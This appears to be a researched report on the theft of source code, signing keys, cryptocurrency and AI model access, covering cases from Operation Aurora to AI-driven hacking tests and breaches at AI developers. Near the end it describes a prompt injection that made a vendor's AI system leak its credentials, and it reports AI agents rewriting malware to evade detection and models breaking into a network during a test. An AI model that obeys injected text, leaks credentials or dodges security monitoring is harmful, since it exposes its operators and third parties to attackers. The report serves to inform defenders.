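In mid-December 2009 Google discovered that intruders had stolen some of its intellectual property. It announced this on 12 January 2010, at a time when few companies disclosed such thefts, and said the attack had come from China. The security company McAfee named the campaign Operation Aurora after a word in the attackers' malware.

*The New York Times* later reported that the theft began when a Google employee in China clicked a link in an instant message, which opened a malicious web page. McAfee found that the attackers were exploiting an unpatched flaw in Internet Explorer, Microsoft's web browser. They needed the message as well as the flaw, because the flaw could be exploited only if someone opened a malicious page. According to the *Times*, they went from the employee's computer to those of a group of developers at Google's headquarters in California, and from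 there to a store of source code. They took code from Gaia, the system that let people log in once to use all of Google's services.

Microsoft had known about the flaw since September 2009 and planned to fix it in February 2010, but rushed out a patch on 21 January after Google's announcement. No patch existed at the time of the attack, so Google's staff could not have protected themselves by updating their browsers.

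The zero-day only got the intruders into their first computer. They still had to reach the source code, and McAfee's investigation of other victims suggests that this was often easy. The programs that stored the code had weak default settings, and few companies had tightened them because they assumed that anyone on the internal network belonged there. Google later dropped that assumption, redesigned its systems to check the user and the device at each login, wherever the device was, and published the design as BeyondCorp.

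The public did not learn for years what the intruders had wanted. Google first said that their main aim seemed to be the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and that they had seen only limited information from two accounts. The theft of the login code became public in April 2010. In 2013 *The Washington Post* reported, citing current and former US officials, that the intruders had also got into a database of surveillance orders, from which China could have learned which of its agents the United States was watching. A list of incidents that recorded Aurora only as a theft of source code would omit the other two targets.

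Google said at least 20 other large companies had been attacked, and press reports later put the total at 34. Adobe confirmed an intrusion on the day of Google's announcement, but most of the others never said publicly what they had lost. China denied any involvement. Chinese spies continued to target login systems, and in 2023 a group known as Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge credentials and break into e-mail accounts.

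### The theft at F5

F5 is an American company whose BIG-IP appliances direct and screen traffic for large websites and corporate networks. On 15 October 2025 it told investors that a state-backed attacker had been in its systems for a long time. The intruder had taken some of BIG-IP's source code and information about flaws F5 had found but not yet fixed.

The second item is unusually useful to a thief. An attacker who wants a zero-day normally has to search for one, but F5's engineers had already found and documented these flaws. Each flaw on the list loses most of its value once F5 releases a patch and customers install it. The source code stays useful longer because the thief can keep searching it for flaws that F5 has missed.

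F5 therefore had a reason to finish its patches before it announced the theft. It discovered the intrusion on 9 August, and the US Department of Justice allowed it to delay the announcement. Until F5 went public two months later, the thief knew about flaws that customers did not know about and could not have patched. On the day of the announcement, F5 released fixes for 44 flaws, compared with six in the previous quarter. CISA gave US federal agencies one week to install the most important ones.

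F5 said that, to its knowledge, none of the flaws the intruder learned about were critical or allowed an attacker to run code remotely, and that it knew of no attacks using them. These statements offer only limited reassurance, because victims tend to miss attacks made through appliances. F5 also found no sign that the intruder had changed its source code or build system, and two outside security firms agreed. If they're right, the intruder had access to F5's development systems but, unlike the SolarWinds intruders, didn't use it to tamper with the company's software.

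F5 has not published a full account of the break-in. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the investigation, reported that the hackers were Chinese and had entered in late 2023 through F5's own software, which staff had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet. By that account, they stayed for more than a year and a half. The material they took could help them attack customers who use F5's network appliances in the same way.

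### A campaign for jet engines

States steal technology through recruitment as well as through hacking, as in Aurora and F5. The Chinese campaign for jet-engine technology combined the two, and US prosecutors attribute both the hacking and the recruitment to the Jiangsu provincial office of China's Ministry of State Security.

In December 2009 Comac, a Chinese state-owned aircraft maker, chose an engine for its new C919 airliner from CFM, a joint venture of the American company GE and the French company Safran. At the time, a Chinese state-owned company was trying to develop a similar engine. According to an indictment that US prosecutors announced in October 2018, hackers working for the Jiangsu office broke into Capstone Turbine, a maker of gas turbines in Los Angeles, by 8 January 2010. Over the next five years they allegedly targeted several other aerospace companies, including firms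 in Arizona, Massachusetts and Oregon that made engine parts. They sent deceptive e-mails and planted malware on websites that people in the industry were likely to visit.

The Jiangsu officers allegedly recruited two employees at the French manufacturer's office in Suzhou, near Shanghai. One, Tian Xi, received malware from an intelligence officer and put it on a company laptop in January 2014. He reported that "the horse was planted this morning", meaning a Trojan horse. The other, Gu Gen, managed the office's computer security. When US officials told the company about the malware, Gu allegedly warned the intelligence officers, whose colleagues then deleted a web address that could have linked them to the malware.

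A better firewall wouldn't have stopped Tian from carrying a USB stick into the office, and the person the company relied on to investigate him was allegedly working for the same people.

Xu Yanjun, a deputy division director in the Jiangsu office, worked on recruiting experts. He used false names, claimed to represent a science association, and invited engineers from Western companies to give talks in China with their expenses paid. In June 2017 a GE Aviation engineer gave a presentation at a university in Nanjing and received $3,500. GE led the world in fan blades and casings made from light composite materials, which other companies had been unable to copy.

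The FBI learned of the trip, and the engineer agreed to cooperate. Xu's requests gradually became more specific. When he asked for technical details, the engineer sent a two-page document that GE and the FBI had chosen. In February 2018 Xu asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop, which would let him skip the search that an outside hacker has to make. Police arrested Xu on 1 April 2018 in Belgium, where he had arranged to meet the engineer.

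Xu became the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial. In November 2021 a jury in Cincinnati convicted him of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and trade-secret theft, and a year later a judge sentenced him to 20 years. He returned to China in a prisoner exchange in November 2024.

The recruiting half of the campaign is therefore better established than the hacking half. A jury heard the evidence about Xu's recruiting and convicted him. The hackers and the Suzhou employees have never stood trial, so the account of their work remains a detailed allegation. Xu's convictions were for attempts and conspiracies, and they don't establish that he got GE's composite designs.

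It is also unclear how much China gained. The C919 still had CFM engines when it began carrying passengers in 2023. The stolen drawings may have saved Chinese engineers years of work, but China did not have a replacement engine ready for the aircraft's first flights. The campaign is better evidence of how persistent an attacker can be. With one goal and a budget for many years, an attacker could try suppliers, websites, employees and visiting experts, and keep going when one of them failed.

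### How AI changes the cost

Finding a zero-day used to take a skilled researcher weeks or months, which limited how many attackers had one. Anthropic's threat team investigated a group it tracks as GTG-10007, which had used Claude models to automate much of that work. The group's members spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, and two were undergraduates. One of their automated workflows analyzed network appliances and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month.

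Some of these possible flaws may not be real, because AI tools also report flaws that do not exist or cannot be exploited. The group did confirm several previously unknown flaws in a major security product on its own test machines. If only a quarter of the appliance findings were real, that would still be at least three a month, or 36 a year, from one workflow. Google counted 75 zero-days worldwide that attackers used in 2024. The comparison is loose, since the students' findings were mostly unused, but it gives a sense of the scale.

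The group targeted about fifty organisations. It took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in South-East Asia. Anthropic calls the work espionage and says some of what the group collected matched the priorities of state intelligence, but it does not name any government as the sponsor. One member had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another. The members might have been working for the state, hoping to sell to it, or building a portfolio to show employers.

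Attackers do not need a team, either. Anthropic also describes a French-speaking activist who, working alone, used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw (a zero-day) in WordPress, a program for running websites, and got into at least four sites with it. The use of a zero-day is now weaker evidence of a government attacker than it used to be.

Newer models are better at this work than those the students used. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, had two OpenAI models look for zero-days in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had success rates of 39% on hard challenges and 63% on easy ones, up from 17% and 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

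The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested whether AI models can carry out a whole break-in. It built a simulated network called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and did not plant any way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

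The models started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to gain control of the Windows computers in the research department without being told how. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which took 15.4 hours, and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which took 42.6 hours. The five hours in Constantin's headline presumably refers to a run faster than the median.

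Several conditions of the test affect what those prices mean:

| Condition | Compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking | Easier than with the public versions, which may refuse |
| Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to alarms | Easier than at a company with an active security team |
| A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off, and the patches dated from before September 2026 | Easier than on a fully protected and updated network |
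| A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services from the start | Easier than AISI had intended |
| The network was small and used no cloud services | Unlike most companies, with an unclear effect |
| No human helped the models | Harder than for a skilled attacker who uses a model as a tool |

The router error matters most because it let the models bypass the machines meant to be their first obstacle. The result is therefore better evidence about moving through a well-protected network than about getting into one. The lack of defenders also matters, since a real security team would have had 15 hours to notice the attack.

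Even so, $168 is a low price for work that would have needed experienced professionals. RAND assumes that an amateur, its lowest class of attacker, has a budget of $1,000, which would pay for five such runs. The price covers only the use of the model. A real attacker would also need to get around the model's safeguards, which someone who had stolen the weights could remove.

AI can also make it easier for spies to stay hidden. The Russian espionage operation that Anthropic investigated used AI agents to check whether security products had begun to detect its malware and, if so, to rewrite it until the products no longer recognised it. Defenders used to create weeks of work for a spy by publishing a description of the spy's tool, but AI may now reduce that work to almost nothing.

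So far, most attackers who use AI don't seem to be using it to find new flaws. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using AI to do familiar things faster and for less money.

Defenders have the same tools. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Centre's head, Richard Horne, pointed to technology companies that now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and to more than a thousand patches in one month for Linux, the operating system on most servers. Spies lose a potential zero-day whenever a software maker finds the flaw first. But customers still have to install the patches, and they were slow to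 do so even before this surge.

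## Theft and misuse of cryptographic keys

Spies and criminals sometimes break into one organisation to get a key that works at many others. Whoever controls the key can impersonate its owner to everyone who trusts the owner's signature. A thief can sometimes do this without having a copy of the key.

### What a signing key does

Signing keys usually come in matching pairs of numbers, one private and one public. The owner signs messages with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that a signature fits its message. If somebody changes one character of the message, the check fails. Working out the private key from the public one would take existing computers far too long.

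Larkfield might use such a pair for staff logins. When an engineer logs in, a login server writes a token with her name and an expiry time, and signs it. The file server checks the signature on the token, not her password, and opens her files. A thief with the private key can write a token in her name, or in the chief executive's, and sign it on his own computer. The file server accepts it because the signature is valid. Strong passwords and MFA don't stop the thief, because he never goes through the login page.

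A thief can also misuse a key without copying it, by getting its holder, or the machine that operates it, to sign something harmful. A copied key works anywhere until the owner replaces it, whereas this kind of misuse lasts only as long as the thief's access or deception. That can still be long enough to do the harm he intends. Running an AI model through somebody else's account, without taking the weights, is misuse of the same kind.

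### RSA's SecurID secrets

The American security company RSA sold SecurID, a small device that displays a new login code every 30 to 60 seconds. Each device contains a secret number, the seed, and calculates the code from the seed and the time. The customer's login server has the same seed, so it can calculate the same code and compare the two. Unlike a signing key, a seed is held by both sides, but anyone who copies either one can impersonate its owner.

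*RSA Executive Reveals More SecurID Breach Details* (Rashid, 2011) reports that intruders sent deceptive e-mails to four RSA employees early in 2011. The attached spreadsheet, supposedly a recruitment plan, exploited a zero-day in Adobe's Flash Player. According to Virus Bulletin's *RSA gives insight into anatomy of attack on its systems* (2011), the intruders then gained higher permissions, copied data in password-protected files to a hacked server outside the company, collected it from there and deleted the files to remove the traces.

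In March RSA told its customers that the thieves had extracted information about SecurID. RSA was confident that the information didn't allow a successful "direct attack" on any of them, but said it could weaken their two-factor logins in "a broader attack". RSA wouldn't say what the information was. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes it as the secret keys that generate SecurID's login codes.

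RSA's assurance was reasonable only in a narrow sense. A SecurID user also has to enter a username and password, but thieves routinely get those by phishing. On 21 May the defence company Lockheed Martin (2011) detected an attack on its network, which it says it stopped before losing any customer, programme or employee data. On 6 June RSA acknowledged that the attackers had used the stolen SecurID information, and offered to replace customers' devices.

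About 40 million SecurID tokens were in use, and an analyst quoted in eWeek's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack* (2011) estimated that replacing them all would cost roughly $52 million. Bobby Kuzma, whose firm supplied security products to RSA's customers, told eWeek that RSA should have replaced them immediately. But the cost gave RSA a reason to wait, and the thief had about two months to use what he had taken.

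### The Microsoft key that nobody can trace

Google has linked the group behind the RSA theft and Operation Aurora to Storm-0558, the Chinese group that later obtained a Microsoft signing key. In May and June 2023 Storm-0558 used that key to read e-mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone.

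Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. It should not have worked for organisations' accounts, but it did because of a flaw in how Exchange Online, Microsoft's e-mail service, checked tokens. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the key and the flaw together let Storm-0558 open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

Microsoft should also have retired the key in March 2021, as it had planned. The company was still replacing its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether that year after the process contributed to a major outage. Nothing alerted staff to how old the active keys were.

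The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the forgeries on 15 and 16 June, through an alert it had built from a detailed access log that Microsoft sold only with its premium licence. Microsoft disabled the key later that month, and Storm-0558 almost immediately went back to phishing the same mailboxes. Victims could have done little to protect themselves. The first warning Congressman Don Bacon noticed was a message from Microsoft asking him to change his password, which doesn't stop a thief who can forge tokens.

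How Storm-0558 got the key remains unknown. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key during its creation and that an attacker had a quantum computer powerful enough to break the encryption. In September 2023 it published what it called the most probable explanation, that a system crash had saved the key in a file that then moved to a less protected network. It later admitted to the Board that it had found no such file, but did not correct its public account until March 2024.

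Microsoft knows that Storm-0558 was in its corporate network in 2021. The group had compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020, and Microsoft then gave the engineer a login without detecting the compromise. Microsoft suspects that the group obtained the key through this intrusion but has no evidence that it did. Investigators identified the attacker, the stolen key and the victims with fair confidence, but not how the key was taken. The case therefore doesn't help rank entry routes, and any table of them would have to omit the theft or list its route as unknown.

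### Bybit's disguised transaction

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept much of its ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a "cold" wallet, whose private keys stay offline. At least three people had to sign every transfer from it. Each signer kept their private key in a hardware wallet, a small device that signs transactions without releasing the key. The signers prepared and reviewed transfers on a website run by a supplier, Safe.

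The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) explains how the attackers got into Safe, and Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what happened at Bybit:

1. On 4 February 2025 a Safe developer downloaded what looked like a stock-investment simulator. It gave the attackers control of the developer's laptop, and they used login tokens from it to get past MFA on Safe's Amazon cloud account.
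2. The attackers altered the code of Safe's website so that it behaved normally until Bybit moved money from its cold wallet.
3. On 21 February Bybit's staff began a routine transfer. The website displayed the correct details but sent a different instruction to the signers' hardware wallets.
4. After a signer approved the instruction, the altered code put the original details back, so the other signers also saw an ordinary transfer.
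5. The signed instruction replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one written by the attackers, who then emptied it.

Attackers took 401,347 ether and other assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. In *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), the FBI put the loss at about $1.5 billion and blamed a North Korean group that it calls TraderTraitor. An investigation for Bybit found no compromise of the exchange's own systems, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). The attackers had three valid signatures, which are all the Ethereum network requires, and never had a copy of a private key.

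CertiK reports that Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last to sign, said he had not checked the transaction on his hardware wallet's screen. Checking might not have alerted him, because, according to Rivas and colleagues, the main difference would have been one changed setting beside a long string of unreadable characters, and Bybit had made a legitimate transaction with the same setting in January. They argue that Bybit should have used a simpler wallet that could make only ordinary transfers, which would have made the malicious instruction impossible and given the signers something they could read.

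Bybit's three signatures gave less protection than three independent checks would have, because the signers all relied on the same altered website. If each signer had a one-in-ten chance of approving a false transaction and they checked independently, all three would approve it only once in a thousand attempts. Because they shared the website, the real chance was probably much closer to that of a single signer making the mistake.

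Attackers also seem to have carried out three large thefts in 2026 without using a copied key. The Block's *North Korea accounts for 76% of 2026 crypto hack losses* (2026) describes the two from April, using research by TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency. The Hacker News' *Bitget Says Suspected North Korean Hackers Stole $351.6M After Backend Compromise* (2026) describes the third, from Bitget.

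| Theft | Loss | How the attackers got the money released |
|---|---|---|
| Bybit, February 2025 | $1.5 billion | Showed the signers a false transaction |
| Drift Protocol, April 2026 | $285 million | Persuaded signers to approve transactions in advance |
| KelpDAO, April 2026 | $292 million | Fed false data to the only checker of transfers between two networks |
| Bitget, September 2026 | $351.6 million | Took over an internal wallet system and faked transaction data |

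Drift Protocol, a trading service unrelated to the sales tool of the same name, had the most patient attackers. People working for North Korea met its employees in person over several months. On 1 April the attackers drained the funds in about 12 minutes, using 31 withdrawals that signers had already approved. The Bitget entry is the least certain, because it relies on the exchange's own account. EconoTimes' *Bitget Says Initial Investigation Found No Private-Key Compromise* (2026) attributes the finding that no private keys were compromised to an initial review.

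### How much thieves take, and who they are

Chainalysis, a competitor of TRM Labs, publishes the most widely quoted totals. Its figures and TRM's are easy to confuse, because some include thefts from personal wallets and some cover only exchanges and other services.

| Period | Company | What the figures cover | Total stolen | North Korea's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Chainalysis | Services | About $2.2 billion | 61% |
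| 2024 | TRM Labs | All hacks it counts | – | 39% |
| 2025 | Chainalysis | Services | About $2.7 billion | 76% |
| 2025 | Chainalysis | Services and personal wallets | Over $3.4 billion | 59% |
| 2025 | TRM Labs | All hacks it counts | – | 64% |
| January–April 2026 | TRM Labs | All hacks it counts | About $760 million | 76% |

Fortune (2025) reports the $3.4 billion total and the 59% share. The $2.7 billion is calculated from CryptoPotato's *North Korea Stole Over $2B in Crypto in 2025*, which reports that North Korea stole at least $2.02 billion and accounted for 76% of losses from services. The $760 million is calculated the same way from TRM's figures of $577 million and 76%.

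The estimates of North Korea's share for the same year, 61% and 39%, may differ partly because the companies count different thefts. Thefts from personal wallets made up 44% of the value stolen in 2024, according to a later Chainalysis estimate in Asia Times, and including them raises the total and lowers North Korea's share. The companies may also disagree about which thefts were North Korean. Police attributions settle some of the largest cases, such as the $308 million theft from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin, which the FBI (2024) and Japanese police attributed to TraderTraitor, but most cases never get that much attention.

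A few thefts account for most of the losses. The three largest of 2025 made up 69% of losses from services, and Finance Magnates' *Crypto Hacks, Theft Hit $3.4B in 2025, North Korea is Top Threat* reports that the largest was more than 1,000 times the size of the median theft. In early 2026, KelpDAO and Drift made up 3% of the incidents and 76% of the losses. These figures imply about 65 other incidents, with an average loss of less than $3 million. North Korea's thefts also became more concentrated in 2025, when it stole about 50% more than in 2024. Asia News Network's *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with $2 billion in 2025* (2025) puts the number of its known attacks 74% below the 2024 figure.

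The totals depend on so few thefts that trends in them mean little. In July 2025, Chainalysis' *2025 Crypto Crime Mid-Year Update* (2025) counted $2.17 billion stolen from services and warned that the year's total could pass $4 billion if the trend continued. The final total was about $2.7 billion, because no later theft was as large as the one from Bybit.

The share of losses from compromised private keys is just as fragile. Chainalysis put it at about 44% for 2024, the largest of its categories. The 2025 share depends mostly on how the Bybit theft is classified, because it accounted for more than two fifths of everything stolen that year. An analyst could call it a key compromise, because the attackers obtained valid signatures from private keys. Chainalysis has also described it as an attack through a supplier, according to The Record's *Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025*.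 Both descriptions are accurate, but the choice between them changes the 2025 share by some 40 percentage points.

### Why these thefts are easier to count

Unlike copied source code, stolen cryptocurrency is gone from the owner's account. The transfer also appears on a blockchain, which is a public ledger, so an exchange would struggle to hide a large loss. Detection rates for large thefts should therefore be close to 100%, and the data hardly need the correction for undetected thefts that can reverse a ranking of insiders and state hackers. Few other records of stolen digital assets have this advantage.

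The ledger is much less informative about how a theft happened. A valid signature looks the same whether the thief copied the key, tricked the key's holder into signing, or was the holder. Anyone could see within hours that Bybit's ether had moved, but investigators had to examine Safe's systems to find out how it was stolen. When an exchange blames hackers for a loss, outsiders often have only its word that no employee helped.

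Thefts from individuals are harder to count, since many victims have no one to investigate for them and some may not know how they lost their money. Thieves seem to be emptying wallets with passwords from the LastPass vaults, which were stolen in 2022, so a theft that is visible on the ledger can result from a breach several years earlier. Totals also change as analysts identify more of the accounts involved. In *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*, Chainalysis expected its estimate of criminal activity in 2024 to keep rising for that reason.

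The mix of attackers doesn't carry over to other assets, either. North Korea has an unusual reason to steal cryptocurrency, because it is short of money and under sanctions. A state that steals jet engine designs or e-mail instead won't appear in these figures, however active it is. The methods carry over better, because deceiving a developer or altering a website would also work against other kinds of target.

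### Hardware that never releases a key

A hardware security module (HSM) is roughly a company's equivalent of a signer's hardware wallet. It creates the key, stores it and signs with it internally, and has no command to export it. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends HSMs or similarly isolated storage for cloud providers' keys, though it acknowledges that traditional HSMs may not scale to the largest systems.

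If Microsoft's key had never existed outside such a device, Storm-0558 could not have copied it and used it elsewhere for weeks. The group would have had to control a machine that was allowed to request signatures and remain undetected there. Every forged token would have required another request, which Microsoft could have logged, and removing the intruders would have ended their access.

But the device signs whatever an authorised machine or person submits. Bybit's hardware wallets worked as designed, and the exchange still lost $1.5 billion. Other defences against copied keys have the same gap. Google records most login tokens as it issues them, so it can reject a forged token that isn't in its records. If an intruder got Google's own login system to issue the token, it would be in those records and would pass this check.

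Stopping misuse means checking or limiting what the key signs:

- **An independent check of the content.** Rivas and colleagues suggest a separate internal service that compares each transaction with fixed rules. Such a service could have rejected Bybit's, provided that it didn't rely on Safe's website for its information.
- **A delay.** Drift Protocol had removed the waiting period for its signers' decisions days before the theft. Even one day would have given staff a chance to notice and cancel the withdrawals.
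- **A narrower key.** Microsoft's key could sign for every consumer account and, because of the flaw, for organisations too. The Board recommends separate keys for each customer, so that a single theft or mistake exposes only one of them.
- **Less within reach.** Bitget says its cold wallets were untouched, so the attackers could take only what was in the wallets connected to the compromised system.

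Some thieves use force instead of deception. Criminals took more than $30 million in the first half of 2026 by attacking or threatening cryptocurrency owners, according to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026). A device that never releases its key doesn't prevent such thefts, because the owner can be forced to approve the transfer himself. If transfers require a delay or the approval of a second signer in another city, the owner can truthfully say that he can't pay at once.

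These limits are easier to impose on some keys than on others. An exchange can delay a billion-dollar transfer by a day, but a login system has to sign tokens continuously, each in a fraction of a second, without human review. For keys like Microsoft's, the practical choices are to restrict what each key can access, replace it often and monitor for unauthorized tokens.

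## What has been taken from AI developers

As of early December 2026, no theft of a leading closed model's weights is publicly known. A closed model is one that customers can use but whose maker keeps the weights private. People have leaked the weights of less important models. Leading developers have lost internal conversations, code and, for about two weeks, control over who could use a restricted model.

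The table leaves out the insider cases of Linwei Ding, Xuechen Li and the OpenAI engineer, none of which is known to have involved weights.

| Date | Developer | What got out | Route | Attacker | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | NovelAI | Source code and weights of an image generator | Break-in to code repositories | Unknown | Files published online |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Discussions on an internal forum | Unknown | A private individual, OpenAI believed | Secret until July 2024 |
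| March 2023 | Meta | LLaMA weights | Approved access | Unknown | Copies spread despite takedown requests |
| January 2024 | Mistral | Weights of an older model | A customer's copy | The customer's employee | File published online |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Source code of Claude Code | Anthropic's own mistake | None | Copied within hours |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Use of Claude Mythos Preview | An API key obtained through a flaw in a data-collection platform | Contractors at data-labelling vendors | Access closed, no weights taken |
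| July 2026 | Hugging Face | Access to its servers | Break-in during a test | OpenAI's own models | Disclosed by OpenAI |
| By August 2026 | About thirty AI companies | API keys from at least one vendor | Malicious instructions to AI systems | The criminal group GTG-50020 | It failed to reach a pre-release Claude model |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Staff records and internal messages | Flaws in third-party software | The security start-up Cathedral | Access closed, no weights taken |

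### Weights that leaked

NovelAI sells subscriptions to an AI service that writes stories and draws pictures. In October 2022, days after the company launched its image generator, somebody published the generator's weights along with company source code. NovelAI said that an intruder had broken into its GitHub account and other code repositories, which shows where the files were but not how the intruder got a login. Hobbyists were soon running the generator on their own computers and blending its weights with those of other models, so the company lost control of both the generator and the models derived from it.

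Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, a link to download the weights appeared on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies, but these requests could not stop people from passing the files directly between their own computers.

The Mistral leak also began with a permitted copy. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and people who tested it noticed that it answered like Mistral's model. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model. The leaked copy was compressed, with its numbers rounded to save space. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help the owner trace a copy and may deter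 an employee who fears being identified.

None of these models had the protection a leading developer would give its best model. NovelAI had built its generator on Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download, and Meta and Mistral had already given their weights to outsiders. The leaks are better evidence of what happens after a developer shares weights than of how someone would steal weights that only the developer holds.

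### Conversations and program code

Early in 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. OpenAI told its staff that April, but didn't tell the public, and *The New York Times* revealed the breach in July 2024. According to the newspaper, the intruder didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives saw no threat to national security and didn't inform the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

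In October 2026, the start-up Cathedral obtained similar material from Anthropic while working under an Anthropic programme that allows outsiders to look for flaws and report them. Four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency, a US cost-cutting body, had founded Cathedral months earlier. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents found ways into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software for tasks such as sales and HR. The agents reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

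The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral's draft report describes it as a wake-up call for American companies, because weaknesses in ordinary business software had endangered one of the most advanced among them. Anthropic says that Cathedral overstated the national-security implications, broke some of the programme's rules and didn't disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum.

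Cathedral and Anthropic also describe the timing differently. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of *The Washington Post*'s coverage, Anthropic says Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, Cathedral's figure of less than 12 hours probably covers only the successful part of the attempt. Anthropic also says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

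Anthropic says the agents saw some business contacts and basic account records, but no customer conversations, model weights or source code for its AI systems. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft for the *Post*. He thought the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better. An intruder in the HR software is several steps from the weights, so Anthropic may be right about the immediate damage. The Slack messages are more worrying than the salaries because intruders at other companies have found working cloud keys in Slack.

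Anthropic had also accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in a release at the end of March 2026. It blamed a packaging error. The technology firm Digital Applied reports in a blog post that the code contained 44 switches for unreleased features and mentioned unannounced models. Copies spread across GitHub within hours. The firm warned that attackers could study the code and then build repositories that trick the tool into running harmful commands. The source code doesn't contain model weights, because Claude Code connects to a model over the internet.

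### Access to a restricted model

Claude Mythos Preview was the first restricted Anthropic model that outsiders are publicly known to have used without permission. Anthropic had offered it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors were using models they hadn't been assigned. The contractors worked at data-labelling vendors, firms whose workers write and rate training examples.

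The contractors had obtained an API key, which lets a program send requests to a model. They got it by exploiting a flaw in a data-collection platform, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's own account. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that this route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it but, like Google with Ding, needed a tip from outside.

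Press reports from April probably describe the same incident. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group on a private Discord channel gained access on the day Anthropic announced the programme for selected organisations, by guessing the model's web address. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group guessed the address using details stolen earlier from Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to train AI models. Fortune (2026) adds that the group used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks.

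The press accounts mention a contractor's credentials and a guessed address, while Anthropic mentions a flaw and a key. The month, the model and the involvement of vendors match, so these are probably accounts of the same incident. In both versions, the intruders combined several routes, and one of them already had some permitted access.

The contractors lost the model when Anthropic closed their access, but until then they could use it without some of its safeguards, as a thief of the weights could. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms these vendors used. The vendors, rather than Anthropic, vetted the roughly 50,000 people who had access to those platforms. Anthropic concedes that someone planning harm could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, much as North Korean programmers get jobs under false names.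 It later reviewed the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse.

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, wanted a model that was not yet available to the public. The group had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial companies and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data. Anthropic reports that the group then attacked a vendor that used AI to run automated evaluations. The group hid instructions in material that the vendor's system processed, and the system followed them and disclosed its credentials. This technique, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and an outsider's text in the same form and can treat the outsider's text as instructions.

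The stolen credentials included the vendor's API keys for several companies' models. GTG-50020 began using those keys to run its own attacks, so the vendor paid for the usage and the activity appeared to be the vendor's. It then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Anthropic doesn't say how many of them lost anything. The group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release Claude model and failed each time. Anthropic says the group never got into Anthropic's own systems.

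Other criminals also steal API keys. The activist who attacked WordPress sites ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, and suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks. Someone who only wants to use a model already on sale can get a stolen key far more easily than the weights, and doesn't need expensive computers to run the model.

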